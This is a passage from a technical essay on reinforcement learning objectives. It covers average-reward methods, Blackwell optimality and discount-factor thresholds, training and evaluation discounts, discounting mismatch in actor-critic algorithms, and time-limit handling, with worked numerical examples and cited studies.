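Even for recurring harms, the penalty has to be large enough. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, removed the episode endings from Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, and let each fall lead straight to a fresh start. The standard reward consists of 1 per step except on a fall, plus forward speed, minus a charge for effort. Diving forward is faster than hopping, so a robot can maximise its average reward by diving, falling and starting again. Most of their continuing agents had a higher average reward than ordinary episodic ones, but collected less than 1,000 between falls, about what the robot would get in an episode by standing still. Removing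 the constant 1 and charging 500 for each fall solved the problem. (At one fall every 100 steps, that charge takes 5 off the average.)

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) found the same trade-off on a simulated humanoid. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard discounted algorithm, on one unbroken stream of experience with a penalty of 10 per fall. Over 10,000 test steps, its policies earned 8.01 per step and fell about 164 times. Policies trained on separate episodes, where nothing after a fall counts, earned 6.16 per step and fell 1.4 times. In a follow-up, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 reduced the falls from 215 to 2, while the reward per step, excluding the penalty, barely changed, from 7.64 to 7.61.

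### When actions cannot be undone

A policy is guaranteed to have the same gain from every starting state only if it always ends up in the same set of recurring states. An environment is unichain if this holds for every policy. It is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. In a communicating environment, where a policy ends up may still depend on where it starts, but the best achievable gain is the same from every state. A weakly communicating environment may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does.

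The argument for average reward depends on these conditions. If the agent in the X and Y example instead stays forever in whichever state it starts in, policy a has a gain of 1 from X and 0 from Y, while policy b has a gain of 0 from X and 1.2 from Y. Neither policy is better from both states, so average reward now also gives only a partial order. Ranking the policies requires weights on the start states, an approach Naik and colleagues rejected for discounting. Their total order depends on conditions they call mild, but an environment with irreversible choices can violate them. The mathematics also becomes more complicated, and Solms gives two sets of Bellman equations for this general case, one for a gain that may vary by state and one for the bias.

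Irreversible actions also create a learning problem that changing the equations cannot fix. In the Last Moment problem, staying in state A has a gain of 0 and jumping to state B has a gain of −1. Average reward correctly ranks staying above jumping because the harm from jumping lasts. But an agent that has to learn this by trying both actions will jump once and never get back to A. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs*, identify weakly communicating environments as the most general kind that an agent can solve from a single stream of experience.

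Such environments allow one sort of irreversible event, but it doesn't affect the gain. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes a test environment with an extra starting state that always gives a reward of −5. The agent leaves this state and can't return, so changing the −5 to −5,000 wouldn't change the best gain. The standard assumptions thus permit one-off losses but exclude mistakes that permanently lower the best gain the agent can achieve.

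### Learning without a discount

Differential Q-learning adapts ordinary Q-learning to this objective. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, introduced it with a proof that it converges. The agent keeps a table of action values Q(s, a) and one extra number, R̄, its estimate of the best gain. Each step goes as follows:

1. In state S, the agent takes an action A, usually the one with the highest value and occasionally a random one. It receives a reward R and arrives in state S′.
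2. It computes the error δ = R − R̄ + max_a Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A).
3. It adds αδ to Q(S, A), where α is a small step size.
4. It adds ηαδ to R̄, where η is a positive constant.

In the two-loop example, all estimates start at zero, with α = 0.1 and η = 1. If the agent first enters the early loop, the reward of 1 gives δ = 1, so that action's value and R̄ both rise to 0.1. The next step gives no reward, so δ = −0.1 and R̄ falls to 0.09. With enough exploration and a gradually shrinking α, R̄ approaches 0.4, and the value of entering the early loop settles 1 below the value of entering the late loop, which is the loss from one trip around the early loop after subtracting the average reward at each step.

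RVI Q-learning (for "relative value iteration"), an older method, replaces the separate R̄ with a quantity computed from the table itself, such as the current value of one chosen state and action. This works because the equation determines the values only up to an added constant, so they can settle where the chosen entry equals the gain. The choice of entry affects how quickly the agent learns. In one test, customers worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrived at a queue with ten servers, and the agent accepted or rejected each one. Over a wide range of settings, Differential Q-learning typically improved from about 2.2 per step, the average reward for accepting everyone, to about 2.6, against an optimum near 2.7. RVI Q-learning did well with a reference entry that came up often, but badly with one from the rare situation in which all ten servers were free.

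The original proof assumed a communicating environment and a solution for Q that is unique up to a constant. Wan and Sutton later showed that both algorithms also converge in weakly communicating environments, where solutions can differ by more than a constant. The theory for average reward is still less developed than for discounted reward. According to *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (2026), proofs for a related method relied on a "local clock", a separate step-size schedule for each state, which discounted methods don't need.

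Much of the difficulty comes from losing γ. In the discounted case, each exact Bellman update shrinks the largest difference between two sets of value estimates by at least a factor of γ, so repeated updates bring any initial guess closer to the correct values. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) notes that the average-reward update for evaluating a policy has no such guarantee under any measure of distance.

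Randomness in the environment can shrink errors at each update, as γ does in discounted problems. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard condition, in which all next-state distributions share a common part of weight β. If β = 0.1, each update shrinks the spread of the errors by at least a tenth. Deterministic loops don't benefit, because their next-state distributions have no common part. For environments that do not mix well in a single step, the paper proposes pulling the learned policy towards a known policy that moves around the state space well. A stronger pull speeds up learning but moves the solution further from the true optimum. In one standard setting, the bound on the worst-case amount of data needed grows as 1/β⁵, so halving β multiplies it by 32.

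### Results with neural networks

Raising γ towards 1 to approximate average reward often fails with neural networks. In the same study, Wan and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 on the humanoid, and four standard algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their margin over a random policy. This may be because the expansion into gain and bias includes the term g/(1−γ), which is 8,000 at γ = 0.999 for a policy that earns 8 per step. The network has to learn this term in every state, and small errors in it can hide the differences between states that determine the best action.

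Their remedy is reward centering, introduced in an earlier paper, which subtracts a running estimate of the gain from every reward while keeping γ. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, it improved the four algorithms' results by averages of 9%, 22%, 51% and 158%. The 158% is for SAC and comes mostly from one task, a swimming robot whose results improved more than twentyfold. Without that task, SAC's average improvement is about 7%. Centering also removed the sensitivity to adding a constant to every reward. Performance still declined as γ approached 1, though less sharply, so γ remained worth tuning. Farrahi and Mahmood likewise found that a centered version of SAC was less sensitive to γ than the episodic version, especially when γ was near 1.

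*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) removes γ from SAC. Its version learns the gain along with a network for the bias-like action values. On six simulated robot tasks with 20 random seeds each, it learned faster and finished with higher scores than three earlier average-reward algorithms, which made no meaningful progress on some of the harder tasks. This comparison shows progress among average-reward methods but is weaker evidence that they beat a well-tuned discounted method. On the swimming robot, ordinary SAC did poorly at the default γ of 0.99 but solved the task after careful tuning of γ.

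Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, trained a neural-network version of differential Q-learning on the Atari game Breakout and found that R̄, the estimate of the gain, could diverge. Adding αδ to a table entry changes it by exactly αδ, but the same update in a network can change the prediction by a different amount. The mismatch builds up in R̄, which is then used to compute the next error. Rojas and Lee instead updated R̄ using the actual change in the network's predictions. This steadied the estimate for all three initial values they tried, with four runs for each, and improved scores early in training.

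Falls and other resets remain a problem for all these methods because someone must decide how large a penalty each one carries. Adamczyk and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty of 100 used in earlier work with one that tracks the agent's recent average reward, so that it suits tasks with different reward scales. They regard even the definition of an optimal reset penalty as an open question.

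## Blackwell optimality and how close to 1 is close enough

Average reward needs no γ, but it doesn't distinguish between policies whose total rewards differ by only a finite amount. In 1962 David Blackwell proposed a stricter criterion that keeps discounting without fixing γ. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some threshold below 1 up to, but not including, 1.

Suppose an agent chooses once between a reward of 3 now and a reward of 1 on each of four steps starting now. All other rewards are 0, so both options have a gain (long-run average reward) of 0, and this criterion can't rank them. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this happens in every episodic task when a designer models its ending as a final state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

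The four small rewards are worth 1 + γ + γ² + γ³, which is 2.95 at γ = 0.8, 3.44 at γ = 0.9 and 3.94 at γ = 0.99. They are worth more than the single reward of 3 for every γ above about 0.811, so taking them is the Blackwell-optimal policy.

### Why such a policy exists

Blackwell proved that every finite problem, meaning one with finitely many states and actions, has at least one such policy. The proof has three steps:

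1. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations, one per state. Solving them by Cramer's rule gives each state's value as one polynomial in γ divided by another.
2. The difference between two policies' values is therefore also a ratio of polynomials. Unless it is zero for every γ, it is zero at only finitely many, so the two values cross finitely often.
3. It is enough to compare policies that always take the same action in the same state, and a finite problem has finitely many of those. All the crossings together are finite in number, so the last one lies below 1. Beyond it the ranking never changes, and whichever policy is best there stays best.

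By the same reasoning, the range of γ divides into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. The two-loop task has two intervals, which meet at γ = 0.841.

The argument fails if the decision process is not finite. Suppose an agent may wait any number of steps k and then collect a reward of 2 − 1/k. The best wait is 7 steps at γ = 0.99 and 71 steps at γ = 0.9999, and it keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is best for all γ close to 1.

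A different objective can also break the proof. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) studies agents that care about the spread of their return as well as its mean. Discounting shrinks both later rewards and the agent's effective aversion to risk in them, so the best rule for choosing actions can change from one time step to the next. There are infinitely many such policies, so step 3 of the proof no longer applies. A weaker result holds if the environment mixes well. Using the discounted agent's rule for time step n at every step is then optimal for the long-run risk-sensitive average once γ is close enough to 1, though how close may depend on n.

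### A ladder of tie-breakers

Arthur Veinott showed in 1969 how to move from average reward to Blackwell optimality through a series of criteria, indexed by a number d that starts at −1. The criteria come from extending the expansion of discounted value, g/(1−γ) + h + …, to higher powers of 1−γ. When γ is close to 1, each term outweighs all the later ones combined, so a later term matters only if all the earlier ones tie.

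If the rewards eventually stop, the terms have a simple meaning. The weight of a reward t steps away is

γᵗ = 1 − t(1−γ) + ½t(t−1)(1−γ)² − …

The first term adds up the rewards, the second penalises their delay, and the third favours spreading them out.

| Criterion | What it adds to the comparison | What it still ignores |
|---|---|---|
| d = −1 | Gain | Any finite difference in reward |
| d = 0 | Bias, or total reward if rewards stop | When equal totals arrive |
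| d = 1 | Total delay, each reward multiplied by its number of steps | How rewards with equal totals and delays are spread |
| Blackwell | All further terms | Nothing, unless expected rewards match on every step |

Choosing between 3 now and four rewards of 1 needs only d = 0, because the totals are 3 and 4. Choosing between 2 now and 1 on each of two steps needs d = 1, because the totals tie and the first option has less delay. Choosing between 2 after one step and 1 now plus 1 after two steps needs d = 2, because both the totals and the delays tie. The second option is ahead by 1 − 2γ + γ² = (1−γ)², which is positive for every γ below 1 but is only 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, a difference few designers would care about.

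In a problem with n states, the criterion with d = n − 2 guarantees Blackwell optimality. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) shows that far fewer levels are enough when transitions are deterministic. If the maximum reward size is also fixed, the number of levels needed grows no faster than the square root of n.

### From a Blackwell-optimal policy to a usable discount factor

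Climbing the ladder directly is laborious. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) found only two existing algorithms for computing Blackwell-optimal policies and knew of no public implementation of either. One solves linear programs whose entries are power series instead of numbers, and the other solves three ordinary linear programs at each level.

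Their alternative is to solve an ordinary discounted problem with a large enough γ. Blackwell's definition doesn't say how large, even for a designer who knows where a Blackwell-optimal policy first becomes optimal, because some other policy might tie with it at a higher γ. For example, suppose an agent can do nothing for 0, or accept rewards of 81, −180 and 100 on three successive steps. The second option is worth

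81 − 180γ + 100γ² = (10γ − 9)².

This is never negative, so accepting is optimal for every γ. But it equals 0 at γ = 0.9, so doing nothing is also optimal there. An algorithm run at γ = 0.9 could return either policy, but only accepting is Blackwell optimal.

A discount factor above the Blackwell threshold rules out such cases. The threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal, and in this example it is 0.9. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that it exists, and is below 1, in every finite problem. Any exact method for discounted problems that uses a discount factor above the threshold therefore returns a Blackwell-optimal policy, which also has the highest gain. Earlier reductions from average reward to discounting needed assumptions about the environment, such as deterministic transitions or the ability to recover from every mistake.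 This reduction doesn't need them, but it requires a γ that is certain to exceed the threshold.

### How close to 1 the threshold can be

No bound on the threshold can depend on the number of states alone. In the factory example, where one accident leads to a slightly higher reward at every later step, shrinking that increase pushes the threshold arbitrarily close to 1. Bounds therefore also depend on the precision of the problem's numbers. Allamigeon and colleagues assume that rewards are integers with absolute value at most W and that transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M.

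Their method looks for the points where two policies' values cross. Earlier work compared every pair of policies. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which roughly halves the degree of the polynomials involved. They write these polynomials in terms of ρ = (1−γ)/γ, so that γ near 1 means ρ near 0. By a classical result of Cauchy, a polynomial with whole-number coefficients no larger than H has no positive root below 1/(2H). A limit on the coefficients is then a limit on how close to 1 the last crossing can be. Since the effective horizon equals 1 + 1/ρ, the results translate directly into steps:

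| Class of problem | 1/ρ at the threshold is at most | Hard cases reach at least |
|---|---|---|
| All finite decision problems | 4W·Mⁿ⁻¹ × the largest binomial coefficient of n + 1 | (2W − 1)·Mⁿ⁻¹ |
| Deterministic transitions, W fixed | exp(c·√n·log n) | exp(c·(n·log n)^(1/3)) |

(Here c stands for a positive constant, which differs between the entries. The upper bounds also cover two-player games in which each state belongs to one player and both see everything.)

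Bounds for deterministic problems are easy to confuse with bounds for stochastic ones. The paper's introduction lists earlier upper bounds of order exp(c√n log n) beside earlier hard cases of order 2^(n/3). The hard cases exceed the upper bounds for large n, so the two can't describe the same class. The paper's later discussion links the smaller upper bound to deterministic problems, while the hard cases rely on chance. For stochastic problems, the new upper bound and the new hard case share the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ and differ by a factor that grows roughly like 2ⁿ. The gap for deterministic problems is wider in relative terms, and closing it is an open problem.

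The hard case with random transitions is a gamble, which Allamigeon and colleagues describe in costs and which is restated here in rewards. In the starting state, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or gamble for an immediate reward of −(2W − 1). If n − 1 draws in a row succeed, each with probability 1/M, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever. Any failure sends it back to the start. Gambling is better than waiting when the total reward from winning, which is about one effective horizon, exceeds (2W − 1)Mⁿ⁻¹. Adding one state to the chain therefore multiplies the required horizon by M.

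### What this means for γ = 0.99

In the lottery with a fee of 1 and a success chance of one half per draw, an agent with γ = 0.99 buys tickets when there are seven states but refuses when there are eight. In the eight-state version, a persistent buyer pays 128 in fees on average, wins after about 254 steps and breaks even after about 382, while the agent that refuses earns nothing forever. With 21 states, the threshold for buying is just above γ = 0.999999.

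Testing a few values of γ would not reveal the problem. In the 21-state lottery, refusing is optimal at γ = 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999, so a designer who tested all five might reasonably conclude that raising γ further would not change the optimal policy.

Using the upper bound instead is safe in theory but requires a very long horizon. For ten states, rewards from −10 to 10 and probabilities given to two decimal places, the bound gives an effective horizon of about 2 × 10²² steps. Standard double-precision arithmetic would round the corresponding γ to 1. Exact linear programming can still use this γ because it takes only a few dozen digits to write, which is how Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain polynomial-time algorithms. For learning methods, the resources needed grow with the horizon itself, not with the number of digits in γ. Allamigeon and colleagues cite methods for unknown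 environments whose resource needs grow roughly as the cube of 1/(1−γ), so moving from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies them by about 1,000.

Dewanto and Gallagher warn that when γ is very close to 1, rounding hides the later terms of the expansion, and the algorithm may return a policy that is only gain-optimal or bias-optimal. So γ must exceed the threshold, but not by too much, and the upper limit depends on the implementation.

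Worst-case bounds can be far larger than necessary. For the two-loop task, which has nine states, deterministic transitions and rewards up to 2, the general formula gives an effective horizon of about 2,000 steps, while the true threshold is 6.3 steps. A designer who wants only the best gain can use a less demanding bound. Allamigeon and colleagues show that in deterministic problems with n states and rewards up to W, a horizon of about 4W multiplied by (n+1)n(n−1)/6 is always enough, which confirms a cubic growth rate known since 1996. This gives 960 steps for the two-loop task and about 6.7 million for 100 states with rewards up to 10.

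Hard deterministic problems also look contrived. Allamigeon and colleagues build them by taking a polynomial with a root close to 1 and using its coefficients as the rewards around a loop, much as in the example with 81, −180 and 100. The gains and losses must almost cancel, and a small disturbance would usually prevent that.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, study deterministic two-player games in which an adversary picks the game and random noise then shifts every reward slightly. With probability 1, exactly one pair of strategies is Blackwell optimal. Near-ties are also rare. If the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, a move that leaves the long-run average unchanged has at most a 1% chance of falling short of the best move by a non-zero amount under 0.001. Asadi and colleagues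 use such estimates to show that a version of policy iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly improves a policy, runs in polynomial time on average over the noise.

This is good evidence that extreme thresholds are unusual in deterministic problems with imprecise rewards. It doesn't carry over to problems with chance. For those, Asadi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that policy iteration can remain slow even after such noise. Chance makes a difference because, as in the lottery, changing the fee or prize by a few percent moves the threshold horizon by only a few percent, so the horizon stays exponential in the number of states.

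### Learning the policy from data

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer knows the problem exactly. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) ask what an agent can establish when it must estimate rewards and transitions from experience. They assume a communicating environment, so exploration never traps the agent.

Their opening example has two states. Staying in the first gives a reward of 2 per step, and staying in the second gives 2 + θ, where θ is an unknown number near 0. Moving from the second state to the first gives a one-time reward of 3, and moving back gives 0. If θ is positive, the best long-run policy is to settle in the second state. If θ is negative, it is to settle in the first. If θ is exactly zero, both states give the same reward per step, so the one-time reward of 3 makes it better to settle in the first.

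The Blackwell threshold is discontinuous at θ = 0. For small positive θ, the required effective horizon is about 2/θ, or 2,000 steps when θ = 0.001, so the threshold approaches 1 as θ shrinks. At θ = 0, however, the threshold is 0, because settling in the first state is then optimal for every γ. Even a tiny error in estimating θ near 0 therefore makes the estimated threshold unreliable.

Computing the best policy for the estimated rewards keeps failing when θ = 0, however much data the agent collects, because random error makes the estimate positive about half the time. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, instead treats nearly equal gains as tied and moves to the next level of the ladder. Its tolerance after t steps is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. The tolerance shrinks to zero more slowly than the estimation errors do, so HOPE eventually distinguishes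 true ties from true differences. Boone and Tuynman prove that its probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero at every level of the ladder.

An algorithm that eventually finds the best policy may still be unable to tell when it has found it. A designer might want the agent to stop and declare, with say 95% confidence, that its policy is optimal. Boone and Tuynman prove that a consistent algorithm like HOPE can do this in finite time only if the environment has a unique Bellman-optimal policy, meaning only one policy's actions satisfy the average-reward Bellman equation in every state. In the example with θ = 0, settling in either state satisfies the equation, although only settling in the first has the best bias. Environments with θ = 0.000001 and θ = −0.000001 produce almost the same data but have different best policies, so no finite amount of data justifies a final answer.

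The condition is the same for every level, so the best gain can be guaranteed in exactly the same environments as Blackwell optimality, even though it might seem easier to guarantee. When the Bellman-optimal policy is unique, it is also the only Blackwell-optimal policy, and HOPE finishes if given a suitable stopping rule. Boone and Tuynman consider it more promising to ask for a nearly optimal policy. That seems reasonable in the example, where the wrong choice at θ = 0.001 reduces the reward by 0.001 per step.

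### Unlimited patience as a design choice

Grand-Clément and Petrik recommend Blackwell optimality for environments with no natural or known discount factor. The designer doesn't have to defend a particular γ, and when two policies earn the same long-run average, the one with the better finite total ranks higher. Blackwell optimality also requires no assumption about which states the agent can return to.

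But removing γ amounts to choosing unlimited patience. In the 21-state lottery, a persistent buyer pays about a million in fees and breaks even after about three million steps, or under four days at ten steps a second. With 41 states, breaking even at the same rate takes more than 10,000 years. The Blackwell-optimal policy buys tickets in both lotteries. Most designers would want different policies for the two, depending on how long the system will run, but the criterion doesn't take running time into account. If the system has a known lifetime or a steady risk of breaking down, that information belongs in the objective, and a finite horizon or a γ below the threshold may describe the task better.

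The learning results add a practical objection. The Blackwell-optimal policy can depend on an arbitrarily small difference in gain, and small differences are the hardest to measure. A designer could ignore differences below a fixed tolerance, but in Boone and Tuynman's example, a tolerance of 0.02 leads to roughly the same choices as γ = 0.99, so the designer is again choosing a horizon.

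## Training with one horizon and judging by another

Engineers commonly train with a lower discount factor than the one they care about because larger values help with planning over long horizons but make learning less stable (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, 2025). For example, a robotics team may judge its robots by total reward over an episode, which means an evaluation discount of γ = 1, but use a training discount of γ = 0.99.

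The team will probably treat the training discount as a tuning parameter, which is all it can be according to Naik and colleagues. Lowering it may only make learning easier, or it may also change which policy the algorithm is searching for, and the configuration file does not show which has happened.

### Why looking less far ahead can help

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain one benefit of a low training discount. Their agent uses data to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state, then plans as if the estimates were exact. The planning loss is the most value the agent gives up, from any state, by following this plan instead of the best policy. The agent plans with the training discount γ, but the values of both policies are measured in the real environment with the evaluation discount γ_eval.

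Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, the agent knows the reward function, and it has n samples of every action in every state. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ R · [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2R/(1−γ)² · √( ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π|/δ) / 2n )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at this γ.

The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon. It equals R times the difference between the two effective horizons, which is 90R for γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, and zero when the two discounts match. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. Model errors build up over a longer plan, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this term by at least 100. With more data, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

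The count |Π| covers every policy that would be optimal for some set of transition probabilities, given the reward function. At γ = 0, barring ties, the only such policy is to take the highest immediate reward. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are included when γ is close enough to 1. The set never shrinks as γ rises, because a policy that is best at γ = 0.9 in some environment is also best at γ = 0.99 in a slower copy where the agent stays put on ten steps out of eleven. A planner with a low γ therefore has fewer policies to choose from, and fewer chances to pick one that looks good only because of noise in the data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this problem planner overfitting.

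If the logarithm stays fixed, the training horizon that minimizes the bound is proportional to √n, so four times as much data doubles this horizon until it reaches the evaluation horizon. The bound is too loose to set γ directly. With ten states, two actions, R = 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and 10,000 samples of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at a horizon of about 10 steps. At that horizon, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the loss is below about 95 out of a possible 100.

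Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems of this size. The agent's data consisted of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each. The average best training discount rose with the amount of data but stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, which is an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with an evaluation horizon of 100 steps. Such short horizons are probably due in part to the test problems, in which each action leads to one of five random states and the effects of a choice fade quickly.

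They suggest choosing γ by cross-validation. The agent plans using two thirds of its data, scores the plan in a model built from the remaining third, and repeats this for each third. The method performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every data size. But the scoring step uses γ_eval, so the method works only if the designer has already decided how much the future matters.

The best horizon also depends on the problem and on what the agent already knows. *POMRL* (2022) finds that the best horizon is longer when the agent starts with accurate prior knowledge of the transitions. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) bound the loss relative to a Blackwell-optimal policy, and their bound includes how much actions influence later states. If actions have no such influence, γ = 0 loses nothing, however long the evaluation horizon. A recommender system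 is close to this case if today's suggestions don't affect how people respond tomorrow.

### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation means limiting overfitting, often by adding a penalty for large numbers in a fitted model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that lowering γ amounts to such a penalty in temporal-difference learning, which updates each state's value using the estimated value of the next state. Training with γ produces exactly the same estimates as training with γ_eval and a penalty of

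λV(s)², where λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ),

provided that the second version also multiplies rewards by γ_eval/γ and the learning rate by γ/γ_eval.

For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05. A state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9. The penalised version also converges to 10, because V = 10 solves 1.1 + 0.99V − V − 0.1V = 0.

Even with unlimited data, this estimate would stay at 10 instead of rising to 100. Unless someone raises γ as data accumulates, the penalty remains after overfitting is no longer a problem.

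Amit and colleagues trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and judged the results by undiscounted return. A γ of around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less data. Results varied widely between robots, and an ordinary penalty on the critic network's weights sometimes helped more than lowering γ.

*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) identifies a weakness in training with a lower γ. If rewards depend only on the state, lowering γ has the same effect on the best policy as adding imaginary observations in which an action leads to every state equally often. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 adds one imaginary observation for every ten real ones, so an action with 10 trials gets 1 and an action with 1,000 trials gets 100, although the second action's estimate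 needs much less correction. An ordinary prior would add the same number to both, and its influence would fade as data came in. The paper's experiments with unevenly collected data did not clearly show the expected harm. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from recorded preferences, lowers the discount only for data points where value estimates vary most.

### Two discounts in one algorithm

In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic estimates values, and training adjusts the policy, called the actor, towards actions with high estimated value. If the objective is discounted return from the start of an episode, γ should appear in both parts. The critic should discount the rewards that follow an action, and the actor's update at step t should be weighted by γᵗ, because an improvement at that step contributes only γᵗ times as much to that return as the same improvement at the start.

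At γ = 0.99, the weight γᵗ on the actor's update falls to 0.007 by step 500, so an actor trained with it would learn almost nothing directly from the second half of a 1,000-step episode. Most implementations drop this weight but keep the critic's discount. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked eight algorithms in a popular code library. All eight omitted the weight, and only one of the accompanying papers acknowledged the omission.

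*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) considers two scenarios. In the first, the true goal is undiscounted return, so dropping the actor's discount weight is correct and the error comes from the critic's discount. Yet PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used actor-critic algorithm) did best with a critic discount below 1 on all six simulated robot tasks.

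Part of the reason is that discounting reduces the noise from distant rewards. To look for other reasons, Zhang and colleagues trained critics to predict the undiscounted sum of the next H rewards. An H below the maximum of 1,024 usually worked best. But when the network had to learn every horizon up to 1,024 regardless of which H was used, an H of 1,024 was almost always among the best. They conclude that the internal features needed for long-horizon values are harder for a network to learn.

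In the second scenario, the true goal is discounted return, so the missing actor weight is the error. Zhang and colleagues restored the weight and compared this corrected version with ordinary PPO on 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. Ordinary PPO still earned a higher discounted return in 8 of them. Their explanation is that late steps help train the network even though they barely count towards the goal. A third version, which used late steps only to train the network's shared layers, beat the corrected one in all 8 cases and roughly matched PPO in 5.

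They then reversed the sign of every reward after γᵗ fell below 0.05, which is about step 300 at γ = 0.99. The corrected version beat ordinary PPO by a large margin in 10 of the 12 cases, because ordinary PPO was learning from the reversed rewards at full weight. Giving late steps full weight therefore helps when they resemble early ones, but can seriously hurt performance when they don't.

### Whether the update follows any objective

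Nota and Thomas asked whether the update without the actor's weight is the gradient of some other objective, meaning the direction in which that objective rises fastest. They prove that it need not be. In their example, the agent moves from a first state to a second with probability p₁ and otherwise ends the episode. In the second state it collects a reward of 1 with probability p₂. Separate parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, control the two probabilities. Writing p′ for a probability's derivative, the updates are

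F₁ = γp₁′p₂ and F₂ = p₁p₂′.

If F₁ and F₂ are the components of a gradient, the derivative of F₁ with respect to θ₂ must equal the derivative of F₂ with respect to θ₁. Here the first is γp₁′p₂′ and the second is p₁′p₂′, so they differ whenever γ is below 1. Restoring the actor's weight multiplies F₂ by γ, which makes the two derivatives equal.

In another example, the update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent must use the same action probabilities in two successive states, and γ is 0. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives −1. In the second, a gives −2 followed by 100, and b gives 2 followed by −100. Always choosing a is best with or without discounting. But the critic estimates only immediate rewards, which are higher for a by 2 in the first state and higher for b by 4 in the second. If the two states are weighted equally, the agent learns to choose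 b and ends with a total reward of −99. With the correct weights, the second state has a weight of zero and the agent learns to choose a. Nota and Thomas point out that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 in longer tasks.

An October 2026 revision of Nota and Thomas's paper limits the proof to updates that use exact values and sum over episodes from the current policy, so it doesn't rule out an objective for other updates, such as PPO's on a fixed batch of data. Methods that omit the weight often work well, and Nota and Thomas regard why they do as an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient, which fits the first of the two scenarios.

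The bias can make the final policy depend on where training starts. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) gives an example with states 0 and 1 in which the agent's action is also its next state. Action 0 gives no reward, while action 1 gives 0.25 in state 1 and −0.75 in state 0. The agent starts in state 0 and chooses action 1 with the same probability in both states. With γ = 0.5, never choosing action 1 gives the best discounted return, but always choosing it gives the best average reward. Without the actor's weight, the update is zero when the probability is 0.5. It raises the probability to 1 from a start of 0.6 and lowers it to 0 from a start of 0.4.

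### Treating a time limit as an ending

A time limit changes the objective if the algorithm treats it as the real end of the task. Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 1 per step forever and γ is 0.99, so every state is worth 100. If training stops each episode after 200 steps and counts no reward after that, a state with ten steps left is worth only 9.6, and one with one step left is worth 1. A robot that can't observe the time remaining gets all these targets for the same state and learns something like their average.

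The fix is to include the estimated value of the next state at the cut-off, which is called bootstrapping. The training target at a time-out is then r + γV(s′), as at any ordinary step, instead of r alone. On the robot's last step, this gives the correct value, 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

Pardo and colleagues compared three ways of handling a time limit on a small grid, all with the same reward function and γ = 0.99. One goal gave a reward of 50, another gave 20, each move gave −1, and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that observes the time remaining and treats the limit as terminal goes to the nearest goal, or stays put if it can't get there in time. An agent that bootstraps at the limit always heads for the 50-reward goal. An agent that treats the limit as terminal without observing the time heads for the nearest goal even when it can't get there in time, which is wrong under either objective.

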